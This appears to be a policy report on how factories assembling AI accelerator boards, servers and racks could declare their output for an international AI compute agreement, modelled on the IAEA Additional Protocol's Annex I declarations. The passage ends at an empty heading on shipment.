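# Declaring the assembly of AI servers and accelerator boards

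## What is assembled, by whom, and what a declaration is for

An assembly declaration for AI hardware is a proposed mandatory report. Factories that mount AI chips on circuit boards and build those boards into servers would tell their governments what they make and how much. The governments would pass the figures to an international body, which would check them. The declarations would help count the world's AI chips, and an agreement limiting AI computing could hardly work without such a count. The factories belong to firms such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, Taiwanese manufacturers that build computer hardware for other companies to sell or use.

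The idea of declaring AI server assembly is modeled on nuclear safeguards. Governments already declare the manufacture of certain nuclear equipment to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. No equivalent exists for AI servers. The case for one rests on an analogy that is loose in at least one respect. Few firms have a legitimate reason to make centrifuge parts, whereas AI servers are commercial goods that sell in the hundreds of thousands every quarter.

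### Why a limit on computing becomes a count of chips

Training an AI model means running an enormous calculation that sets the model's internal values. Proposals to restrict dangerous AI often cap the size of that calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic on two numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and put runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans.

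Outsiders cannot watch a data centre's operations happen, but the hardware limits them, because the total cannot exceed the number of chips times the speed of each times the time they run. Scher and colleagues calculate this limit for 16 Nvidia H100s, the data-centre chip they use as a yardstick. At the efficiency they assume, each chip does about 989 trillion useful operations (FLOP) a second, so the group does roughly 1.4 × 10^21 a day and would reach 10^22 in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. The draft therefore largely exempts groups of up to 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) and requires states to keep larger groups in declared facilities. Within 120 days, each state would submit a register of these larger groups, listing the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and would update it at least every 90 days.

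So checking compliance with a rule about computation requires knowing how many chips exist and where they are. A verifier also has to learn what the chips are running. This is a harder technical problem, and work on it can start only once somebody has found the chips.

Many existing AI chips are poorly accounted for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch could name the owning company for 15.7 million of them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and left 3.36 million to a mix of smaller firms and unknowns. It had identified the actual buildings for only 15 per cent of the total, though it had searched only for large sites. An assembly declaration would do little to track these chips, apart from whatever old production records could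 add. It would be more useful for future chips. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the means to restrain AI, tracking new production looks considerably easier than tracking chips already sold.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise verifiers against relying on the size and power use of data centres to find AI chips. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, of which only a small fraction are likely to house AI chips, and a state could cheat by hiding its chips among ordinary computers or spreading one training run over several modest sites. New chips at least come from known plants, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced ones.

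### The route of one accelerator

An Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit, a type of chip first used for video games that now does most AI work) starts at a fabrication plant, usually one belonging to the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC. The plant forms dozens of copies of the chip's circuits on a silicon wafer, a disc that is then sawn into separate pieces. A packaging plant joins each piece to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which is fast enough to keep the processor supplied with data. The resulting unit is the accelerator, a chip package built for AI computation and the thing a verifier ultimately wants to count. An accelerator can't work by itself, so a server factory solders or clamps it to a circuit board, often with others, to make an accelerator board. Boards go into a compute tray, a flat server unit that also holds ordinary processors, cooling and connections. Trays slide into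 a rack, a cabinet of trays and switches that one firm sells and another runs as a single system. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack, for example, links 72 GPUs. A truck takes the rack to a data centre, where technicians connect it to power, coolant and the network.

Scher and colleagues list the GB200 NVL72, a rack of this class, as an example of a chip group over the 16-H100 threshold. Under their draft treaty, a single rack would oblige its owner's government to declare the site. The treaty could therefore already cover a rack when it leaves the factory.

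An assembler is any firm that builds accelerator boards, trays or racks, whether it sells them under its own name or somebody else's.

### Who does the building

A company can buy AI servers from a branded maker such as Dell, Supermicro or Lenovo, choosing from a catalogue of machines that the maker sells, installs and services under its own name. It can also buy them from an original design manufacturer (ODM) such as Quanta or Wistron, an assembler that designs and builds hardware for other companies to sell or use. ODMs have few customers, who order in bulk. TechInsights' *ODM Sales Soar as Hyperscalers and Cloud Providers Go Direct* describes these customers as cloud providers, which rent out computing by the hour, and hyperscalers, the largest technology companies, which have vast data centres of their own.

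These buyers fill whole halls with identical machines and employ engineers to specify and repair them, so they get little from a branded vendor's catalogue or service contract and would rather not pay for either. They can also have the ODM change the design to suit their buildings. Smaller buyers have more use for what branded vendors offer. Ordinary enterprises and sovereign AI projects, meaning computing capacity that a government sponsors for national use, tend to prefer those vendors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arm servers capture over 45 percent of data center market revenue*.

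The direct route is the larger one by revenue. In *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter*, Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), of the market-research firm IDC, put ODMs' direct sales for the second quarter of 2026 at $89.7 billion, or 53.9 per cent of all server revenue. Dell came next with 13.4 per cent. The split can move quickly. The ODMs' share had been 60.6 per cent a year earlier, and in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion in the First Quarter*, Seminara and Fernandez (2026) reported that it fell from 64.1 to 50.2 per cent in the twelve months to the first quarter of 2026.

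These figures could mislead someone drafting a declaration because they record who sold a server, not who built it. ODMs also build machines that branded firms sell, so a Dell server may come from a factory that Dell does not own. The reporting duty has to fall on the plant, because a duty on sellers would miss the place where the accelerators are during assembly.

Revenue is also a poor measure of the number of chips. Revenue from servers with GPUs rose 28.1 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026 while the number of such servers fell 10.8 per cent, because the average price climbed to nearly $170,200. Makers attributed the increase to memory prices and scarce components. Dividing revenue by average price gives a little over half a million GPU servers in the quarter, but the number of accelerators is still unknown because one server may hold a single accelerator or eight. A useful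 declaration would have to state the number of accelerators directly.

### What a declaration does

In arms control, a declaration is a state's formal statement of what it possesses or does, required by an agreement and checked by the other parties or a body acting for them. The practice is a century old. Parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed their capital ships and the tonnage of each. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their declared weapons. States in the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them.

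A declaration is useful even though a government can lie, because it replaces a vague suspicion with a claim that others can test. Suppose a state declares that a plant shipped 40,000 accelerator boards last quarter. Inspectors can compare that figure with the accelerators that went into the plant and the boards that customers received. If they find a working plant that the state did not declare, the omission is itself a breach, and they do not have to prove what the plant was building or for whom.

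*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, distinguishes confirming that a state has accurately reported its computing from confirming that it has no unreported computing. Declarations directly help with the first task. For the second, they provide only a list, which intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspectors may use to notice computing that is missing from it.

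*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a register of AI chips to the accounts that states keep of their nuclear material. The idea of declaring assembly borrows from a different part of nuclear safeguards, the Additional Protocol, which a state adds to its safeguards agreement to give the IAEA more information and access. Annex I of the protocol lists 15 manufacturing, assembly and construction activities that the state must declare, along with where they take place.

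An export licence is a government's permission for a sale, granted or refused before the goods leave. In November 2026, for example, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A declaration does not permit or forbid anything. It would also cover servers that never cross a border and plants whose customers are all above suspicion, which licensing offices have little reason to look at.

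Licensing can still help a verifier because it leaves records. It already affects assemblers. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) counted integrators, the firms that build controlled chips into larger systems, among those that the January 2026 US export rules affect. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to check that exported chips stay where they are supposed to be. They think the same methods could help monitor international agreements.

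What inspectors learn from a site visit depends heavily on the information they have beforehand. In a server plant without a declaration, they could count the trays on the floor that day but would have no figure to compare the count with.

### Where the idea stands in late 2026

No government or treaty body appears to have drafted or adopted a rule under which states would declare AI server assembly to one another. A similar national reporting rule could exist, in Taiwan for instance, without having drawn much notice abroad.

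The nearest text is Article VI of the MIRI draft, written by private researchers. Under it, an international technical body would monitor AI chip production from the fabrication of memory and logic chips through "testing, packaging, and assembly". An annex would specify these activities, but nobody has written it. In the chip industry, "assembly" commonly means packaging, the step that produces the accelerator, so a government could read the article that way and leave out all its server factories. The notes to an online version, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, remove this ambiguity by listing "server assembly" alongside packaging and testing, but a treaty would need to do so in its own text.

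Official bodies have been less specific. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that trusted and confidential ways to verify claims about advanced AI could reduce international tension, though a disclaimer notes that its views are not necessarily those of the United Nations. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and India, signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, which is a statement of common purpose rather than a declaration of output. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI), the signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. They also plan five working groups, one of them on supply-chain cooperation, according to The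 Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. Neither account mentions a duty on assemblers to report output, and neither Taiwan nor China signed.

Any serious limit would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing. In September they agreed to hold a regular exchange (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. A few days before the meeting, a channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents was still not operating. The results that Bessent described did not include counting hardware.

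Anyone drafting an assembly declaration, or deciding whether to trust one, needs to know whether firms and states can declare assembly accurately. With half a million GPU servers sold in a quarter, an error of 1 per cent is about 5,000 machines. Even if each held only one H100-class chip, that would be some 300 times the quantity at which the MIRI draft begins to require monitoring. They also need to know whether assembly is a chokepoint, a step that every product must pass through, that happens in few places, and that is hard to bypass or rebuild elsewhere. Packaging looks like one. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain concentration, reports that TSMC does roughly 90 per cent of advanced packaging. Server assembly involves many more firms and needs far less specialised equipment. A state could accurately report every board assembled at its listed plants while somebody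 mounts loose accelerators in an unlisted workshop.

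## How nuclear manufacturing is declared under Annex I

In the IAEA's first decades, its safeguards tracked nuclear material. A state reported its uranium and plutonium and inspectors checked the accounts, but a factory that built enrichment machines and held no uranium generally had nothing to report. The discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq in 1991 persuaded the agency's members to ask states for more information, and in 1996 and 1997 a negotiating body called Committee 24 worked out the Additional Protocol.

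Article 2.a.(iv) of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997), the template for each state's own protocol, requires a state to declare manufacturing. The state must describe the "scale of operations" at every place where an Annex I activity goes on. A firm with three such workshops appears three times, and a workshop counts even if no nuclear material ever enters it.

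The wording "scale of operations" is vaguer than the agency's staff wanted. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reports that early drafts required each location's production capacity and current output. Brazil objected that a state should be free to withhold such sensitive information. Belgium would have accepted capacity but thought firms would be reluctant to release production figures. The United States wanted the agency to be able to compare the two, because a large gap between capacity and output might point to undeclared nuclear work. Germany answered that order-of-magnitude estimates would be enough. The chairman replaced the required figures with "scale of operations", and no delegation commented further.

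The negotiators were in unfamiliar territory because private firms that nuclear regulators did not generally supervise carried out many of these activities. Negotiators of a rule for server assemblers would face the same problem.

### The fifteen activities

The activities fall into three groups by purpose.

| Purpose | Annex I activities |
|---|---|
| Enriching uranium | (i) making centrifuge rotor tubes or assembling gas centrifuges; (ii) making diffusion barriers; (iii) making or assembling laser-based systems; (iv) electromagnetic isotope separators; (v) columns or extraction equipment; (vi) making aerodynamic separation nozzles or vortex tubes; (vii) making or assembling uranium plasma generation systems |
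| Running reactors | (viii) making zirconium tubes; (ix) making or upgrading heavy water or deuterium; (x) making nuclear-grade graphite; (xii) making control rods |
| Handling and reprocessing used fuel | (xi) making flasks for irradiated fuel; (xiii) making criticality safe tanks and vessels; (xiv) making machines that chop up irradiated fuel; (xv) building hot cells, which are shielded rooms for remote work on radioactive material |

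Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that most easily sustains a chain reaction. It takes up almost half the Annex I list because there are several unrelated ways to do it. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

The entry closest to server assembly is (i), which covers making rotor tubes for gas centrifuges and assembling the centrifuges themselves. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas inside a rotor tube, a thin-walled cylinder made to very close tolerances, whose wall moves at 300 metres a second or more, so that the heavier atoms drift outwards. The declaration must include firms that make only the tubes and firms that buy tubes and assemble centrifuges, but it need not include firms that make only the motors.

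Several definitions are based on measurements. Graphite is of nuclear grade if its purity is better than 5 parts per million boron equivalent and its density is above 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre. Hot cells are covered if they have a total volume of at least 6 cubic metres and shielding equivalent to at least half a metre of dense concrete. An official can check these values on a specification sheet without asking what the product is for.

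Committee 24 argued about purpose when it drafted the heavy water entry. One draft limited the entry to production "for nuclear reactor use". Australia and others objected that a state with a heavy water plant but no suitable reactor could then leave the plant undeclared, and the committee dropped the phrase. Australia wanted the record to show that the entry covered production for all purposes. Germany, which had wanted to keep the phrase, replied that not being very explicit about details sometimes helps in reaching consensus.

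### Filling in the declaration

The article gives no numbers, so most of the practical detail is in the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), which replaced a first set from 1997. The guidelines are advice, and only the protocol binds a state. But with minor exceptions, every state that had submitted declarations before 2004 had followed the guidelines.

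A state makes a separate declaration for Article 2.a.(iv). The heading gives the state's name, the declaration's serial number and the period it covers, and the state numbers each entry. Later declarations can cite entry 2 of declaration 5 as "5-2".

Each combination of location and activity gets its own entry. A company that makes zirconium tubes and control rods at one address needs two entries, and so does a company that makes zirconium tubes at two addresses. The state gives the number of the Annex I item, the name of the organisation and the address where the work happens, not that of a parent company's head office. The agency needs this address to locate the workshop relative to other declared sites and, if necessary, to specify in a notice of access exactly where inspectors will go. If the address is at all ambiguous, the state must add geographic coordinates.

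In the column for the scale of operations, the state briefly describes the activity and its products, so that the agency can see how they relate to the country's nuclear programme. It then gives either the plant's approximate capacity and how much of it was used, or production alone. Giving production alone leaves out the comparison with capacity that the United States had argued for in the negotiations. The state may also name areas where it would want managed access, meaning arrangements that protect secrets during a visit.

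The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force. Updates are due by 15 May each year and cover the previous calendar year. If an entry has changed, the state resubmits all of it with a reference to the old one. The agency assumes that any entry an update does not mention still holds. The first declaration includes work that stopped before the end of the period, and every declaration includes production for export. When a plant stops making an item for good, the state files one last entry and then leaves the plant out of later declarations unless production restarts.

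If a workshop opens on 1 January, the agency may not hear of it until 15 May of the following year, sixteen and a half months later. A calendar this slow would be of little use for the MIRI draft's register of AI chips, which would be updated every 90 days.

### Ruritania's centrifuges

The IAEA illustrates how much detail it expects with a sample declaration for an invented country, Ruritania, dated 14 October 2001. Rotating Machines Inc., of 17 Cook Street, Palo Bajo, makes rotor tubes and assembles centrifuges for a pilot enrichment plant. The company can produce about 200 tubes and assembled centrifuges a year and made 20 "during the period". Ruritania adds that some areas will need managed access.

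The other entries are equally short. Deuterium Ltd can produce about 200 tonnes of heavy water a year and had about half of that capacity in service. Specialty Metals Co. can make about 1,000 tonnes of graphite a year and ran at about 60 per cent of capacity. All but about 10 tonnes of its graphite went to non-nuclear uses. It also makes beryllium and bismuth, which Ruritania reports voluntarily because they are not on the list.

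An inspector can check even an entry this short. The 20 centrifuges should have gone to the pilot plant. If 60 new ones are there, Ruritania either has a second source or has made a false declaration. If only five are there, someone should be able to account for the other 15.

The example has a flaw that a form for servers should avoid. Ruritania describes the position "as of" 1 October 2001 instead of over a period, so a reader cannot tell whether Rotating Machines made its 20 centrifuges in a month or a year, or how much of its capacity it used. The first update, for the last three months of 2001, reports that Deuterium Ltd has expanded to about 300 tonnes a year but omits Rotating Machines, so the old entry stands and the agency receives no new centrifuge figure.

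### What a state need not declare

A state does not have to declare a general ability to make Annex I items if nobody is making them. A workshop may own every machine tool it needs to make rotor tubes and not be declared until it makes some. This limits the paperwork, since many engineering firms could in principle make something listed in Annex I, but it also means that the agency sees capacity only where there is production.

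A state also does not have to declare manufacturing that someone carries out on its behalf in another state. The IAEA leaves this to the other state's export declarations, which should generally cover it. Export declarations come under a separate list, Annex II, and are more demanding. Every quarter, the state reports the identity, quantity and destination of each export of listed equipment or material.

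The export declarations have gaps, however. They exist only if the other state has a protocol of its own. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2022), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, also notes that many but not all of the technologies in Annex I appear in Annex II. Some exports also fall below a reporting threshold. For example, a state reports exports of nuclear-grade graphite only if more than 30 tonnes go to one country in twelve months.

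Foreign manufacture is routine for ODMs, though it may be an exception in the nuclear industry. A server rule that adopted this exclusion would therefore need an export declaration at least as good as the nuclear one.

### From the company's form to the state's declaration

A government has to collect reports from companies before it can make its declaration. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collects these reports and compiles the national declaration from them. The draft *Report Handbook for Sites of IAEA-Selected Facilities*, from May 2008, contains the forms that the bureau shares with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

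Companies declare manufacturing, assembly and construction on Form AP-F. The form is for sites of nuclear facilities that the IAEA has selected from a US list; other locations use a parallel set of forms. The company fills in one AP-F for each activity. It enters its site code, an activity code from 1 to 15 that corresponds to the Annex I item, and the building where the work happens, with room numbers if useful. It marks the activity as new, changed, unchanged or ceased, and gives its approximate production for the past calendar year in items or kilograms.

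The manufacturing form has no box for capacity, although the handbook's form for uranium concentration plants does. The country that drafted the manufacturing form had wanted the IAEA to compare capacity with output, but the agency could not do so from that form.

Companies round their production figures by a fixed rule:

- Below 10, they report the exact number.
- From there up to 1,000, they round to the nearest ten, so 27 becomes 30 and 148 becomes 150.
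- At 1,000 and above, they round to two significant figures, so 1,525 becomes 1,500 and 15,782 becomes 16,000.

This rounding matters little for centrifuges, because the reported figure for a workshop that makes a few dozen is off by five at most. The error grows with output, so a plant that made 104,000 accelerator boards in a year would report 100,000 and leave 4,000 uncounted. Counting accelerators would require exact figures, which a factory should be able to supply.

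A company official signs a certificate that the information is true and complete to the best of their knowledge. The annual forms are due by 31 January, which leaves the government three and a half months to assemble the declaration before 15 May. If a company finds an error or something changes, it has 30 days to send an amendment.

The draft estimates the annual burden of all the protocol's reports, of which manufacturing is only a part, at 3,357 hours and $139,142 for about 129 respondents, or roughly 26 hours and $1,080 each. The estimate accompanied a proposed rule, and both the forms and the costs may have changed since 2008. The burden is low largely because companies have to report so little. For manufacturing, they report an approximate figure once a year.

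### When inspectors may visit

Declaring a workshop does not put it under regular inspection. Article 4 of the IAEA's model text bars the agency from "mechanistically or systematically" verifying what a state has declared. The agency can request complementary access, a short-notice visit outside routine inspection, but the grounds depend on the kind of place. For example, it may choose to visit a declared uranium mine simply to make sure that nothing undeclared is happening there. But before it can visit an Annex I workshop, it needs a question about whether the declaration is correct and complete, or an inconsistency in the information.

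The agency first asks the state about the matter and gives it a chance to explain, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. If the agency still wants access, it sends written notice at least 24 hours ahead, with its reasons and a list of what the inspectors will do. The inspectors come during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. State officials may accompany them but may not delay them.

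Once inside, inspectors can look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and examine production and shipping records that are relevant to safeguards. In a server plant, the records would matter most. Inspectors can count items at places that hold nuclear material, but in an Annex I workshop they could do so only as one of the "other objective measures", which need the approval of the agency's Board of Governors and consultation with the state.

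A state can also avoid the visit if it is "unable" to provide access to an Annex I location. Article 5.b then requires it to "make every reasonable effort to satisfy Agency requirements, without delay, through other means". The article does not define inability or list the other means. Presumably they include documents, photographs and interviews, none of which is as good as a visit.

Stronger rules apply if the workshop is on the site of a nuclear facility. The agency does not have to raise a question first, the state cannot offer an alternative to access, and notice can be as short as two hours if inspectors are already there for another inspection. Ruritania's centrifuge maker comes under these rules because its building is on a nuclear site, but its heavy water producer does not, as it appears to have its own address.

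Managed access lets a state restrict what inspectors see without refusing them entry. A state can ask for it to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons, and the agency must then agree on arrangements. These must not prevent the agency from resolving the question that prompted the visit.

A server rule modelled on Article 5.b would let inspectors into an assembly plant only after something looked wrong. That may be tolerable if they can find discrepancies in other ways, such as comparing a plant's figures with those of its suppliers and customers, but it would be a poor basis for regular counting. Iran accepted much closer monitoring of its centrifuge workshops under the 2015 nuclear deal, which shows that states can agree to more.

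### The nuclear-weapon states declare less

All this applies in full to states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty could choose which of the protocol's measures to accept. The Board of Governors asked them only for measures that each had identified as helping non-proliferation and that fitted its treaty obligations.

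Britain accepted the Annex I duty only for activities that involve links with fuel cycle operations in a non-nuclear-weapon state. This condition is in the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom* (2024), which has been in force since the end of 2020. Britain would have to declare a British company that made rotor tubes for an enrichment plant in Germany, but not one that made them only for British use.

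This exemption is reasonable for a treaty that allows Britain to have nuclear weapons. British declarations are useful mainly for what they reveal about other countries, because the agency is not trying to find out whether Britain has a secret bomb programme. A similar exemption would not suit a limit on AI computing. The United States and China are among the states that such a limit would most need to bind, and declarations covering only their foreign business would leave out most of what needed to be declared.

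### What earned an activity a place on the list

Mayhew quotes at length an explanation of how the agency's staff chose the activities, given during the negotiations by Richard Hooper, then its director of concepts and planning. Hooper said they had aimed to list every known process for obtaining nuclear material and then to identify indicators that such a process existed. He classed some indicators as necessary and sufficient conditions for the presence of a process and others as suggestive.

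An indicator is necessary if the process cannot run without it, and sufficient if finding it shows that the process is present. Gas centrifuges come close to meeting both conditions, because a centrifuge enrichment plant cannot run without them and a machine built to that design has hardly any other use. Hooper put beryllium metal, which can reflect neutrons back into a reactor's core, among the suggestive indicators because other materials do the same job. Boron-10 is used in control rods, but it has other uses and was not necessarily suspicious. But the existence of tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the yield of some nuclear weapons, was enough to show that there was nuclear material somewhere.

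The committee left out all three, though Hooper may not have wanted this. Mayhew uses Hooper's statement as a standard for deciding which technologies deserve attention first, whereas Rosenthal and colleagues, citing the record of the same meeting, say the staff made a strong case for including all three. Either way, tritium had a good claim to inclusion and was left out because it lacked support among the delegations. The chairman said on the record that states should consider reporting such materials anyway, which is why Ruritania voluntarily reports its beryllium.

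Some activities on the list would also fail a strict version of the test. In the Ruritania example, nearly all the nuclear-grade graphite goes to non-nuclear customers, so making it is hardly sufficient evidence of a reactor. Hooper's distinction is better understood as a way to argue about which activities to list than as a rule that produced the list.

The agency's staff wanted states to declare maintenance of some equipment, because a state might have bought its machines instead of making them but would certainly have to maintain them. Several states wanted the word "maintenance" deleted, and the chairman's next draft left it out. Anyone who lists server assembly activities will have to decide whether to include repair shops, which handle accelerators without building anything new.

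### A list that nobody had amended by 2022

Under Article 16.b of the protocol, the Board of Governors can amend Annex I on the advice of a working group of experts that is open to all member states. Amendments take effect four months later, and no parliament has to ratify them. Some delegations had wanted the agency's full membership to approve amendments, and others had wanted each state to consent for itself. Belgium proposed the expert group as a compromise.

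By 2022, 25 years after the protocol's approval, no one had used the procedure. An advisory committee on strengthening safeguards, which met between 2005 and 2007, discussed updating the lists but could not agree on a recommendation on any topic. In *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, a conference paper from later in 2022, Mayhew argued that the committee failed partly because it had been a political exercise from the start. He called for regular technical reviews, because invoking a procedure that nobody uses becomes a political act.

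His study had found three candidates for addition to Annex I: accelerator-driven systems, which can produce plutonium without a conventional reactor; breeding blankets, in which neutrons turn other material into plutonium or tritium; and the extraction of tritium. He also named nuclear-grade graphite as a candidate for removal. It has become much easier to obtain since 1997, and experts might conclude that reporting it no longer helps.

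Enrichment technology changes slowly enough that a list from 1997 is still useful. AI hardware changes much faster, and a list of assembly activities that named particular products or a fixed performance threshold could be out of date within a few years. The list would need an amendment procedure at least as quick as the one in Article 16.b, with set dates for using it.

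## From packaged chip to working rack: the stages of assembly

A list of assembly activities has to match what server factories do, and a single factory rarely does all of it. One plant may solder accelerators to boards, another may fit the boards into trays, and a third may fill the racks, so all three could truthfully report the same accelerator.

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack, for example, has 72 GPUs. Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components* describes 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run a server's ordinary software. Each tray holds two boards, and each board has two GPUs and one CPU, so a rack has 36 boards and 36 CPUs.

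| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Accelerators in each GB300 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board making | Accelerators, CPUs, small components, bare circuit boards | A tested accelerator board | 2 |
| Tray assembly | Boards, network cards, drives, cooling parts | A tested compute tray | 4 |
| Rack integration | Compute trays, switch trays, power shelves, coolant pipes | A tested rack | 72 |
| Cluster integration | Racks, network switches, cables | Several racks working together | 72 per rack |

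### The industry's numbered levels

Manufacturers number the stages of server building from L1 to L12. Trade reports use the same numbers, though not always for the same things. GIGABYTE's *Server Manufacturing Levels*, from a Taiwanese server maker, has the clearest definitions of the four that matter most, and the levels have these meanings below:

- L6 is a barebones server: a case with a motherboard, power supply and cooling, but perhaps no processors or GPUs.
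- L10 is a complete server that works by itself.
- L11 is a complete rack with its power, network and cooling connected.
- L12 is a cluster of racks that the maker has connected and tested together.

*Server Manufacturing Levels Defined* (2024), from the custom server builder AMAX, describes the other levels. At L1 to L5, workers turn metal and plastic parts into a tested enclosure. They add GPU and network cards at L7, drives at L8, and processors and memory at L9. AMAX's L11 can already cover several racks, and *EXX Integration Infrastructure*, from the integrator Exxact, uses L12 for delivery and installation.

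L6 is the hardest level to use for counting chips. A server with plug-in GPU cards has no accelerators at L6, because the cards are added later. But *Supply Chain Topology*, by the Taiwanese ODM Wiwynn, puts board soldering in L5 and L6, and a GB300 board already has its GPUs when it leaves the soldering line. One firm's L6 output could therefore include every accelerator it handles and another's none, so a government that asked its assemblers for "L6 output" could not meaningfully add up their figures.

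### Making and testing the board

A board plant receives packaged accelerators, CPUs, memory and thousands of smaller parts. A printer spreads solder paste on the bare circuit board, placement machines set the parts on the paste, and an oven melts the solder to form the joints. The industry calls this surface-mount technology, or SMT.

The equipment is ordinary in electronics manufacturing, but large accelerators are hard to solder well. Their solder joints are hidden under the package, so plants check them with X-rays. A large package can also warp with heat. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis of Nvidia's newest rack, reports that Nvidia added a stiffener to its latest GPU package to prevent warping. A bad joint is expensive because the board already carries two GPUs and a CPU. After inspection, the plant powers up the board and tests its processors and connections.

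Some plants stop at this stage. *Wistron opens first US mass-production plant* (Lee, 2026) reports that Wistron's new Texas factory makes GB300 baseboards in volume. Plant Services puts the investment at $700 million and identifies the product as the GB300 Superchip, Nvidia's name for the board with two GPUs and a CPU. A factory that shipped only these boards could handle tens of thousands of accelerators and truthfully declare that it had built no servers.

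### Building the tray

At L10, workers fix the boards into a flat metal case and add four network adapters, storage drives and a data processing unit (a chip that manages network and storage traffic). They press cold plates (metal blocks with channels for coolant) against the hottest chips. Liquid provides about 85 per cent of the GB300 tray's cooling and fans provide the rest, according to Chu and colleagues, so workers have to fit both hoses and fans into a crowded case, along with dozens of cables.

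A GB200 or GB300 tray takes two to three hours to assemble, according to Andrew Bell, Nvidia's senior vice-president of hardware engineering, in Fast Company's *Where Nvidia is going, it doesn’t need cables*. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* gives about 100 minutes for the GB300. One crew building all 18 trays one after another would therefore need between 30 and 54 hours per rack. The 50 or 60 cables account for more than 100 steps, and Chu and colleagues note that the most important cables are easy to scratch.

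Bell said that when production began, workers had about a 20 per cent chance of getting a tray right the first time. The rate improved, but Nvidia was sending parts to contractors and partners such as Dell, and each new factory had to learn the job for itself. Anyone building these trays secretly would have faced the same difficulty, even with a supply of boards.

A finished tray is a complete server. According to GIGABYTE, the maker starts the server and checks that it detects every component and has the right firmware, the low-level software stored in the hardware. The maker then runs the processors, memory and power supply under heavy load, a test called burn-in, so that weak parts fail in the factory rather than at the customer's site. GIGABYTE does not say how long burn-in lasts, but this presumably depends on what the customer specifies.

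Counting entries in test logs is a poor way to count trays. If only one tray in five was right the first time, many must have been tested more than once, so a verifier would have to count the distinct serial numbers that passed.

### Filling the rack and testing it

At L11, the compute trays slide into a cabinet with nine switch trays, which carry data between the GPUs. NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a guide to the closely related GB200 rack, lists the other main parts, including power shelves, a metal bar that distributes current, manifolds that carry coolant to the trays, and a backplane of copper cables at the rear. According to Chu and colleagues, the backplane has about 5,000 cables, and packing them in has caused reliability problems.

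The rack then needs tests that a single tray does not. Technicians check for leaks, because a failed joint could spray coolant over electronics worth millions of dollars. They also measure the flow and pressure in the coolant loop. For this family of racks, Chu and colleagues give a maximum working pressure of 5 bar, and the parts must withstand at least 15 bar without bursting.

A GB300 rack can draw up to 142 kilowatts, so a factory running 50 of them at full load would need about 7 megawatts, plus the cooling to remove that much heat. This makes rack testing the hardest stage to fit into an ordinary workshop. The power supply also limits how many racks a plant can test at once, so inspectors can compare it with the plant's declared capacity. This limit can change, however. NVIDIA says that Wistron simulates its burn-in rooms before building them and has cut their power demand by 20 per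 cent by arranging racks better.

A rack under test is a working AI computer, and even a single rack exceeds the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. A treaty would have to specify how long a factory may run racks under test.

Plant capacity in racks is a poor guide to the number of accelerators. Supermicro's *Rack Integration* advertises a worldwide capacity of 5,000 racks a month. That would be 360,000 GPUs a month if every rack held 72, but Supermicro builds many kinds of rack, and some hold far fewer accelerators or none.

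### Shipment and the last connections

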